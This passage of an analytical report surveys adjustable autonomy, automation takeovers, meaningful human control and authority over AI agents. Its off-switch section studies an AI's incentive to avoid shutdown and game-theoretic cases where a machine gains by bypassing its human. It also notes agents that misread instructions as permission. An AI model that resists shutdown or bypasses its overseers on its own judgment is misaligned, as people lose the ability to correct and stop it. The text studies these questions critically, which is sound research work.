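*Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (Calhoun, 2022) takes a firmer position, placing adaptable automation at the forefront of human-automation teaming. The experiments offer several reasons to agree. A person who has just decided to read a hazard sign knows that the goal has changed, while the software has to infer it. Adaptable automation needs no trigger, so it avoids the errors that triggers can cause. It also can't surprise the operator with a change, and it makes clear who has authority over the level.

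Giving operators a choice does not always help, however. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people supervising uninhabited vehicles choose how much information the automation gave them about its advice. This did not make them use the automation more accurately than a fixed setting did. They were choosing the amount of information, not the level of autonomy, so the result is only indirect evidence against Calhoun's position, but it is a reason not to assume that operators will always pick the setting that helps them most.

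The best reply to Calhoun is that a person sometimes can't change the level. An unconscious F-16 pilot can't hand over the controls, and nobody can adjust a drone after its radio link fails. Chiou and colleagues defend mixed initiative for this reason, even though it did not beat human switching on their real robot. They didn't test such emergencies, and an ordinary experiment probably wouldn't happen to include one.

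Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine's interference adds 20 seconds to each mission but occasionally prevents an accident that would take two hours to fix. The interference saves time overall if it prevents more than one such accident every 360 missions. At that rate, an experiment with 12 missions in each condition would have about a 97% chance of including no such accident in a given condition, so it would probably record the delay but not the benefit.

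The reply justifies letting the machine act when the person can't, which is a much narrower power than changing the level whenever a score drops. Otherwise, the evidence favours having the machine suggest changes and the person decide. If the person doesn't answer and waiting is dangerous, the machine can take over, much as Friday did for its users' meetings.

### How far the experiments generalise

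Reviews that pool many experiments give a more favourable picture of adaptive automation. In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson combined studies from 2000 to 2025 in settings relevant to industry and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. These results are a good reason to vary the level of automation, but they don't show whether people would have made the same changes as well as the machine did, or better.

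The experiments on that question are small. By a standard calculation, an experiment in which 12 people try both arrangements has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 0.9 times its standard deviation across people. With separate groups of 12, as in the process-control experiment if its groups were equal, the difference between groups has to be at least about 1.2 standard deviations. Most useful improvements in a control room would be smaller than that, so either arrangement could still be better even when these experiments find no significant difference.

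The participants and tasks limit the conclusions too. Most of Chiou's robot operators were young men from the university, and eight of the 12 in the real-robot test had taken part in the simulation. The missions in Parasuraman's experiment added up to one hour per person, which is long enough to show whether an aid relieves a busy novice, but far too short to show whether operators lose skills or learn to work around a trigger they dislike. Vogl's pilots were experienced, but their simulator was much simpler than a cockpit. The findings most likely to apply elsewhere are those with an obvious mechanism, such as the conflict over control when the software has no information about a change of goal.

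That mechanism could easily affect AI agents, whose users often change their minds mid-task. *Adapt and Overcome* asked 103 people about an AI teammate whose autonomy varied across ten imagined situations in incident response, and followed up with 22 interviews. It suggests setting an agent's autonomy separately for each phase of the work, based on how formal and predictable the team's tasks are. The proposal is sensible, but it rests on what people expected to help, and Fern's drone experiment showed that such expectations can be wrong.

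## Can people take back control in time?

When a machine hands a decision to a person, its designers assume that the person is able to make it. That person may have spent hours watching the machine work, or may not have been watching at all, but must still understand what is happening and act in time.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why taking back control is difficult, using industrial process plants as the main example. Designers automate a plant partly because they think people are unreliable, then ask the same people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Designers also automate whatever they can, leaving the operator with the tasks nobody knew how to automate. Manual skills fade without practice, but operators need them only when something has gone wrong, and must then be more skilled than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced a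 control system is, the more may depend on its operator.

Better machines don't necessarily make it easier for people to take back control. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* uses case studies to argue that technology has become faster and more reliable but the ironies remain. If a machine fails only once a year, its operator has little reason to watch it closely and almost no chance to practise taking over.

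### Four ways to be unready

A drone operator could be unready to take over in several ways, and fixing one may do nothing for the others:

- Lost situation awareness: the operator doesn't know where the drone is or how much battery it has left.
- Complacency: the information is on the screen, but the operator has stopped checking it because the software is nearly always right.
- Decayed skill: the operator knows what is wrong but hasn't flown by hand for a year.
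- Mode confusion: the operator understands the situation and can fly well, but is wrong about which mode the drone is in.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system. People with this bias may favour the system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

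Mode confusion is a particular risk in adjustable systems because each added level of autonomy is another mode to track. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines a mode error as taking an action that suits one mode while the machine is in another. The officer who readied Patriot's launchers in 2003 while the batteries were in automatic mode made this kind of error. Sarter and Woods (1993), who studied how airline pilots use cockpit automation, titled one paper "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* attributes mode problems to people misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, or having trouble predicting what comes next.

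On 6 July 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, were too high as they approached San Francisco. The pilot flying selected a mode for changing altitude, but the plane began to climb because the crew had set a higher altitude in case they had to abort the landing. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally maintains the plane's speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers alone. The pilot expected the autothrottle to keep the plane at 137 knots, but the speed fell to about 103. The crew tried to abort the landing only when the plane was below 100 feet. It hit a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

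Nothing on Flight 214 had broken, and the cockpit display showed that the autothrottle was in HOLD. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (Mumaw, 2024) lists the flight among several accidents in which the interface left the crew with an incomplete understanding of what the automation was doing.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a trade-off in which the more a machine does, the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it fails. They named this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. They had tested it in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation (DOA). A machine has a higher degree of automation if it does more within one stage of a task, or if it also takes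 on later stages, such as choosing what to do as well as analysing information.

The experiments used very different measures, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by score, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means a higher degree of automation always went with a higher score, −1 means it always went with a lower score, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

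| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
| --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |

These figures show how consistent the effects were but don't measure their size. Results for situation awareness were also mixed. Five experiments found that it fell, two found that it rose and four found no effect.

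The trade-off was sharpest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. For the survey drone, the boundary lies between software that points out people on the ground and software that also decides how to fly around them. The researchers suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and recommend leaving them some of the choices if they may have to take over. This is plausible, but judging from the published results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 seems to come from those two alone.

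Most of the experiments used students, so the results might not apply to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. Eight crews worked through realistic procedures with four degrees of automation, and in each scenario a pressure relief valve failed to close. Situation awareness was better with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the valve.

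Earlier nuclear experiments had similar results. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes one in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped when something failed. The researchers identified 17 probable cases of operators losing track of the plant, but on closer analysis did not find the expected drop in performance.

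Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the 2020 study:

- The valve failed, not the software that was helping the crews.
- The awareness test asked which readings were important, not what the readings were.
- The crews themselves reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, as the trade-off predicts.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure.

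Jamieson and Skraaning held to their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). To answer the objection about sample size, they added data from two more scenarios and still found no significant effect on response time or performance.

The objection that the valve failed, rather than the software, is stronger. If software keeps working and helps a crew deal with faults, more of it should make a stuck valve easier to handle. But the stuck valve also stopped the software from continuing its procedure, so the crews had to act without some of its help. The study is good evidence that more automation doesn't always harm professionals' performance. It is much weaker evidence about software that gives professionals wrong advice, and accidents like Flight 214 show that experienced crews can also lose track of what automation is doing.

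### How long drivers take

The best measurements of takeovers come from cars that drive themselves but sometimes need the driver. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from a request or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

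*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control across 520 experimental conditions. Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they did not need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Age had no consistent effect.

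Liang and colleagues give examples from several experiments:

| Situation | Average time | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young drivers, light traffic, no other task | 2.58 seconds | 0.97 |
| Young drivers, heavy traffic, talking on the phone | 3.66 seconds | 1.24 |
| Young drivers, reading, no urgency | 3.61 seconds | 1.79 |
| Older drivers, reading, no urgency | 4.33 seconds | 1.84 |
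| Watching a video, visual alert only | 2.42 seconds | 1.09 |
| Watching a video, visual alert and vibration | 1.88 seconds | 0.80 |

Average takeover times hide the slow drivers, who are in the most danger. Takeover times have a long tail, so a lognormal distribution is a reasonable rough model. On that assumption, about 13% of the young drivers on the phone in heavy traffic would take more than five seconds, and nearly 2% more than seven. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) similarly describes collisions as outliers in the distribution. It also points out that the meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well.

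Liang and colleagues distinguish between drivers putting their hands back on the wheel and, later, consciously starting to control the car. Studies they cite found that the time needed to get physically ready changes little between situations, probably because it is largely a reflex. Liang and colleagues therefore measure takeover time up to the first deliberate input, usually when the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake more than 10% of the way.

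Even a deliberate input doesn't prove that the driver understands the traffic, since someone can swerve around an obstacle into a car they haven't seen. Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and about ten seconds adequate. Compared with the 2.72-second average, those figures suggest that a safe takeover takes several seconds longer than a first movement. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds and more than 330 metres in ten.

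### What helps

Advance warning has the best direct evidence. Drivers with more time generally take over more smoothly and crash less, though the benefit levels off. Liang and colleagues warn that a request that comes too early can look like a false alarm. They propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer, but their review doesn't establish how large the buffer should be. The car would also have to assess the driver's condition correctly. Warning works only for problems the machine can detect.

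A gradual handover gives the person time to catch up while the machine does part of the work. Suppose a car is travelling at 120 kilometres an hour towards an obstacle 200 metres ahead. At a constant speed, it reaches the obstacle in six seconds. If it first brakes to 60 kilometres an hour, at three metres per second squared, it takes about nine seconds. The extra time and lower speed are good reasons for a car to slow down as it prompts the driver to take over. The case for sharing the steering is weaker, because the driver and the software may work against each other, as happened when Chiou's robot and its operators kept taking control from one another.

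Displays can show what the machine is doing and what it is set to do next. A presentation from NASA suggests that this could help people respond to failures better without losing the benefits of automation. But the 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that better displays reduced the trade-off, though it had too few studies to rule this out. More informative displays also worsened situation awareness among the Army pilots in Vogl's study. A few prominent signals seem more promising than a full account of the machine's reasoning. On Flight 214, a clear warning that nothing was controlling the speed would have been more useful than the word HOLD.

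To counter skill decay, Bainbridge suggested short periods of manual control or practice in a simulator. The driving studies offer some indirect support, since people took over faster the second time. But practice within a single experiment shows little about skills that fade over months or years. People also lose some of the automation's benefits when they work manually, so a simulator is the better choice where a mistake could hurt someone.

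If a machine can fall back to a safe state, people don't have to take control by a deadline. A Mars rover can stop, a spacecraft can enter safe mode, and a car can pull over if its driver doesn't respond. When a safe state exists, this is the most dependable remedy because it works even if the person is asleep. A fallback is harder to arrange for an airliner close to the ground or a car in a tunnel with nowhere to pull over. It should start automatically if nobody responds, since an unready person can't be relied on to start it.

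### Reviewing an AI agent's work

Someone who reviews an AI agent's work usually has more time than a driver, but much more to understand. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a series of blog posts, applies Bainbridge's argument to office workers who monitor such agents. Some remedies from cars and control rooms suit this work better than others, and the argument for using them here rests mostly on analogy.

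Suppose a coding agent works overnight on the online shop's software and changes 3,000 lines. If a developer can carefully review 300 lines an hour, checking everything takes ten hours. The developer will be tempted to skim, particularly if the agent's last twenty changes were fine. A single request to approve this much work can be as hard to answer properly as the many small requests that cause approval fatigue.

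A safe fallback is the easiest remedy to transfer. The agent can work on a separate copy of the code while the shop keeps running on the old version. Nothing reaches customers until the developer approves it, and the developer can take as long as necessary. This doesn't work for actions that take effect immediately, such as sending emails or paying suppliers, so those need limits or approval beforehand.

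Gradual handover also transfers well to coding agents, as review in stages. If the agent stops after every 300 lines and has wrongly assumed that discounts apply after tax, the developer can correct the assumption before the agent builds the other 2,700 lines on it. The agent has to wait at each stop, so it makes sense to stop at important design decisions instead of after a fixed number of lines.

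A coding agent can give advance warning by asking the developer to look closely at the parts it is unsure about. However, this could also encourage the developer to skip everything else, including mistakes the agent hasn't noticed. A statement of the agent's plan, like a display of a machine's intent, gives people something to compare the result with. A summary written afterwards is less reliable because the agent may repeat any misunderstanding in it. The developer should therefore also look at the changed code and run tests that the agent didn't write.

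Developers who never write code may gradually get worse at judging it, so it makes sense for them to keep writing some themselves. A team could also plant a few known mistakes in the agent's output to check whether reviewers are still reading it. People often miss a reliable system's first failure but get better at spotting later ones, so planted mistakes might also make reviewers more alert to real ones.

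## Does adjustable autonomy keep humans in authority?

A developer who approves 3,000 lines of an agent's code without reading them still has formal authority, which is the right to set how much the agent may do and to change that setting. People can keep this right but lose effective authority, which is the ability to use it.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that in long chains of delegation, a person can keep nominal authority but have no real connection to the result. At worst, the person becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a failure they couldn't control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. After a Patriot system shot down a US Navy F-18, an Army board recommended a reprimand. This looks like an example, if Hawley is right that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

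Four questions help to show how much authority people have over an adjustable system:

1. Who sets the level of autonomy?
2. Who can change it while the machine is working?
3. Does that person know enough to change it well?
4. Will the machine comply?

A user manual usually contains the answer to the first question and part of the answer to the second. The rest depends on how people and machines behave in practice.

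### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons called for "meaningful human control", a standard that a bored person pressing a button could not meet. The phrase caught on before anyone had defined it in detail. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) based a definition on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs rescuing fails the first condition, while someone acting under brainwashing meets the first but fails the second.

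Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these ideas into two conditions for machines:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would be different too.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

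Good results alone don't prove that a system meets the tracking condition. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies accurately, but it relied on the snow behind the wolves and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that identified soldiers by a similar coincidence in its training images would fail the condition even if it had never hit a civilian.

Tracing can fail even when nobody intends harm. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition is not met because nobody both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

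Under this definition, the relevant reasons can belong to designers or legislators rather than the operator. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the traffic laws, not its driver's personal interpretation of them. A machine can therefore be under meaningful human control while the person operating it has very little authority. Meaningful control also doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls it and is therefore to blame.

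### The argument for variable autonomy

*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) argues that variable autonomy, another name for adjustable autonomy, can provide meaningful human control. Designers have to decide in advance which permissions, tasks and information can be transferred between a person and a machine, who may transfer them, and what triggers a transfer. They also have to give whoever takes over the right information at the right time. Accountability requires much the same things, so designers who plan for transfers of control also have to work out who is responsible for what.

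Their main example is Apple's credit card, which ran on a lending system from the bank Goldman Sachs. Some men received much higher credit limits than their wives, in some cases even though the wife had a better credit score. When customers complained, staff told them that an algorithm had made the decision and that they couldn't challenge it. Customers had to wait six months to appeal. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination, but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to complaints. Methnani and colleagues argue that with variable autonomy, a disputed decision would pass to a particular person who could see the reasons for it and correct it.

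That would have helped, but so would a fixed rule that sent every complaint to a trained employee. The benefit comes from giving someone the information and power to act. A good adjustable system needs to do this, but the argument doesn't show that adjustable systems generally do. Patriot crews, for example, could switch modes, but in 2003 they had almost no evidence besides what the machine gave them.

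Methnani and colleagues accept that assuming a person can take over immediately is risky. They also think the machine should sometimes start a transfer of control, for instance when the person is unresponsive or under extreme stress. They offer no experiment, though researchers have begun to design some. Verhagen (2024) describes a method for checking whether variable autonomy keeps firefighters in meaningful control of their robots. It measures traceability from people's responses during and after a simulation, then uses interviews to find out the reasons for those responses.

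### How authority can move elsewhere

The strongest argument against adjustable autonomy is that the operator chooses a setting but other people decide what it does. A coding agent's vendor chooses the modes, the default and what the automatic reviewer treats as dangerous. Once a user selects Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier makes all the later decisions about individual actions. If the vendor updates the classifier, the same setting may permit different things. Consent given once is also applied to cases that nobody considered, as when a shop owner approves a list of packaging suppliers and the approval is used to buy a desk lamp from one of them, which the owner never agreed to.

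Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, adds that the oversight left to the operator can make matters worse. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green concludes that people can't reliably do what any of these approaches asks of them:

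- Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate.
- Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, which increased detention.
- In some experiments, explanations of an algorithm's advice made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

Oversight that doesn't work can still make an algorithm look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that if the score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the court's worries about its accuracy remain.

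The overseer can also become a scapegoat when the system fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology's vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green's evidence counts heavily against asking people to approve one machine decision after another, as permission prompts do. It counts less against having a planner review a Mars rover's route using pictures that the route-planning software didn't have. Much of the evidence concerns officials checking the predictions of a system that an agency adopted because it predicts better than they do. Green also allows that better design may help. For example, people make better use of an algorithm's advice if they have to make a preliminary judgment before seeing it.

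Green proposes moving human authority to an earlier stage. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve that justification. This also sets a machine's level of autonomy, but an institution decides the level instead of the official using the algorithm.

### Laws, standing orders and other authority in advance

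Defenders of written policies can reply that much human authority already works this way. Legislators aren't present when a judge applies their law, and an admiral who issues standing orders doesn't approve each shot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's similar argument that autonomous weapons can stay under control without a person approving each attack if commanders follow NATO's targeting procedures. They agree that the person in control doesn't have to be near the attack in time or place. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander would have to judge how well the weapon can obey the laws of war in the place where it will be used, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could hijack it. A procedure can require a commander to know these things even when the commander has no way to find them out.

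*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Its example is a professor whose agent answers letters and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving each one would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so the professor writes an agenda that sets out the agent's goals, the limits on its actions, the values it should weigh, and the situations in which it must ask. The professor later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

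Inspection matters because some mistakes only show up across many decisions. Suppose the agent declines meetings only for good reasons, such as a clash with an earlier booking. Students tend to ask at short notice, so they receive most of the week's refusals, which the professor would never have wanted. A prompt before each refusal probably wouldn't have revealed the problem, but a weekly review could. Baum and colleagues describe such an agent as tracking proximal reasons, such as a full diary, but failing to track distal ones, such as a commitment to teaching.

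They think the professor has to answer for the agenda and justify it to the people it affects, even when a particular refusal isn't the professor's fault. They also think people should put off using a high-risk agent if it can't follow such an agenda or leaves records that nobody can practically read.

This reply refutes the claim that authority requires a person to approve each action, but it doesn't restore any authority that the operator has lost to a vendor. Citizens can vote out the people who made a law, and courts can hear cases that legislators didn't foresee. Users who object to a vendor's policy for a coding agent can complain or switch products. A standing order that is never reviewed reflects only the consent given when it was issued. Baum and colleagues themselves say that affected people need recognised standing and resources to challenge what an agent does.

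People can also use their authority selectively. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who let agents write the code and do much of the technical review. The operator still decided which of the agents' lessons became a lasting part of the project and what went into the live product, and gave the agents no access to the live product's data. This focuses human attention where a mistake would persist or reach customers. The operator still needs judgment, though, because when one agent reviews another's work, the operator has to work out what the reviewer actually checked.

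### When does a machine gain by deferring?

Neither kind of authority is much use if the machine resists it. Almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a machine would do better by leaving its off switch enabled.

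In their game, a robot can act without waiting for the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. If *U* is the action's value to the human and switching off is worth 0, a rational human allows the action only when *U* is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which can't be less than the value of acting or of switching off.

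Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's agent is considering a purchase worth 10 if the owner wants it and −20 if not. The last column assumes that the owner gives the wrong answer equally often in both cases:

| Agent's confidence that the owner wants it | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an owner who is never wrong | Waiting is worse if the owner is wrong more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
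| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% of the time |

An uncertain agent gains a lot by waiting, even for a fairly unreliable owner. An agent that is certain gains nothing, and it should bypass any owner who sometimes makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the gain from waiting when the robot's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

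Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π′(*U*) measures how sharply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot does better by waiting when it is uncertain and the human's choices reflect what is good for them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, if the human isn't fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

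*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot made as uncertain as possible would defer too often to be useful, so designers can't solve the problem that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss of usefulness is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Deferring to a human is sometimes wrong. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The theorem also assumes that asking the human has no drawbacks, that the robot faces only one decision, and that it can't learn what the human wants in any other way. A robot that could learn another way might disable the switch, find out what the human wants, and then decide.

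The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files, which works on either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the user knows which version is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

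| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version running | +3 | −5 |
| New version running | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, without revealing which code it has, a user with the old version should refuse and one with the new version should agree. The average result is 1. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. Even a perfectly rational user therefore does better if the assistant sometimes bypasses them. But if the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision and the average would be 2. Partial remedies are less dependable. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human somewhat more information can make the best assistant defer less often.

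In all these games, the machine calculates whether to defer. If it is overconfident or underrates its user, it will calculate that it should carry on, and those are cases in which people badly need the switch. Today's AI agents don't generally estimate a user's utility in this way, so the games are a better guide to design than to how a current agent will behave.

A more direct approach is to make stopping the machine independent of its judgment. On 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), demanded in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that an authorised person always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. He wants the controls on a model's access and actions to be outside the model, where it can't tamper with them. Limiting the power to authorised people also excludes the toddler. But someone still has to notice in time that the model needs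 stopping, and stopping has to be safe, which it isn't for a car halfway through overtaking.

### A rover, a fighter and a coding agent

The four questions have very different answers for three of the systems described earlier:

| Question | Mars rover | F-16 ground collision avoidance | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the level? | Planners, before each drive | Engineers, long before the flight | The user, from the vendor's modes |
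| Who can change it mid-task? | Nobody on Earth in time, though the rover stops at limits the planners set | The pilot, if conscious | The user, with a keystroke |
| Does that person know enough? | Usually: planners study pictures and simulations beforehand | Often not when the system acts | Often not: most testers approved a dangerous command |
| Will the machine comply? | Yes, as far as its sensors can detect the limits | Yes, the pilot can interrupt it | Usually, but agents have misread instructions as permission |

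The coding agent is the easiest of the three to adjust, but its user may have the least effective authority. The rover's planners can't intervene during a drive, but they keep their authority because they can study the ground beforehand, the rover can safely wait for them, and they see what happened before they plan the next drive. A coding agent's user gets some of the same advantages if the agent works on a separate copy of the software.

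When the F-16's system recovers from a dive, it tracks the reason that matters, which is the pilot's purpose of getting home alive, even though taking the controls away looks like the clearest loss of authority. An unconscious pilot whose aircraft is diving at the ground hasn't decided to dive, so an aircraft that followed the position of the stick would defeat that purpose.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a related system that steers aircraft away from each other. Pilots can override it but should normally defer to it in a split-second emergency. Much of a pilot's responsibility is therefore to check before the flight that the system will let them do what they ought to do. If its designers made that check impossible, they may be responsible for an accident.

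The same reasoning could excuse almost any takeover if a machine may decide what people really want. It works for the F-16 because practically every pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground, and any conscious pilot can cancel the takeover. A coding agent could not justify ignoring an order to stop by assuming the user would be glad to have the work finished.

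## Does adjustable autonomy settle whether a machine is a tool or a teammate?

How much independence a machine has is a poor guide to whether it is a tool or a teammate. The F-16's collision avoidance system can take control from the pilot, but few pilots would call it a colleague. A survey drone that checks with its operator before approaching people has much less authority, yet their exchanges look more like teamwork.

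Calling a machine a tool or a teammate affects what people expect of it. People expect a tool to do what it is set to do, and they blame its user or maker when things go wrong. They expect a teammate to also notice trouble, speak up and perhaps take a share of the blame. Researchers disagree about which label suits a machine that switches between taking orders and acting alone.

### Tool, subordinate or team member

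Shneiderman, a computer scientist, writes in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that "computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners." He thinks Sheridan and Verplank's scale misled designers into believing that more automation must mean less human control. The two can increase together. For example, a phone's camera sets the focus and steadies the picture, while its user chooses what to photograph and can touch the screen to refocus if the camera has focused on a bush instead of a person.

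Shneiderman's most detailed example is a device that gives hospital patients pain relief:

| Design | Automation | Human control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A drip delivers a fixed dose | Low | Low |
| Software sets the dose from sensor readings | High | Low |
| The patient squeezes a trigger, within a dose limit | Low | High |
| The patient squeezes a trigger, and software works out a safe dose for that patient | High | High |

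Sensors can't measure how much pain someone feels, so the second design leaves out the most important information, which the fourth design lets the patient supply. Shneiderman accepts that some machines, such as airbags and pacemakers, must act too fast for people to control them, and that people ride bicycles or play the piano partly to exercise their own skill. A more recent chapter, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), repeats that designers should often aim for high automation and high control together.

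This works best when people can express what they want with a button or a touch. The amount of control someone has is harder to judge when an agent spends a night rewriting software. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy, and without them a designer can't easily show that a product has high levels of both.

Miller and Parasuraman model the machine on a capable human subordinate, who is neither a tool nor an equal partner. The supervisor remains responsible for the outcome. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, calls this relationship inherently hierarchical, although the two sides may negotiate over a plan.

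A good subordinate also understands a lot without being told. A football captain doesn't have to tell teammates not to shoot their opponents. Miller calls this shared background the "backplane". Some drones have a crude version of it, such as a rule to fly to a set point if they lose their radio link. Miller would extend it so that drones check with their supervisors before following orders they might not survive. In 2014, Miller could also assume that machines never deliberately mislead their supervisors, which is less safe to assume about AI agents that describe their own work in ordinary language.

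Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, start from what people need in order to work together:

- A Basic Compact: everyone agrees, often without saying so, to work towards shared goals and to tell the others before dropping out.
- Mutual predictability: each can anticipate the others well enough to plan their own actions.
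- Mutual directability: each can change what the others are doing when priorities change.
- Common ground: they share the knowledge and assumptions that the work depends on, and repair misunderstandings.

Automation often falls short of this. For example, an aircraft's software can compensate for ice on a wing without telling the crew, who find out only when the software has almost reached its limit. Klein and colleagues saw policies like those in KAoS as one way to make agents directable. But they doubted that any automation foreseeable at the time could fully enter into a Basic Compact, and thought agents might one day join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking everything literally. Language models have since become far better at interpreting instructions, so that comparison is now more dated than the list of requirements.

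Researchers on human-autonomy teaming set conditions for calling a machine a "teammate". Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare an autopilot with a wingman, the pilot of an accompanying aircraft. A pilot's life may depend on either, but the pilot treats the autopilot as part of the controls and would probably recoil at having an autonomous drone replace a trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. The pilot can easily check what an autopilot does, but has to believe that a wingman will help if something unexpected happens.

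Lyons and colleagues expect an autonomous machine to direct some of its own actions, adapt and learn. For it to be a teammate, the machine and the people it works with must also depend closely on each other, share goals and communicate. A warehouse cart that plans its own work and steers around the staff has plenty of autonomy but no such relationship with them. Lyons and colleagues also concede that the line between automation and autonomy depends on who is judging.

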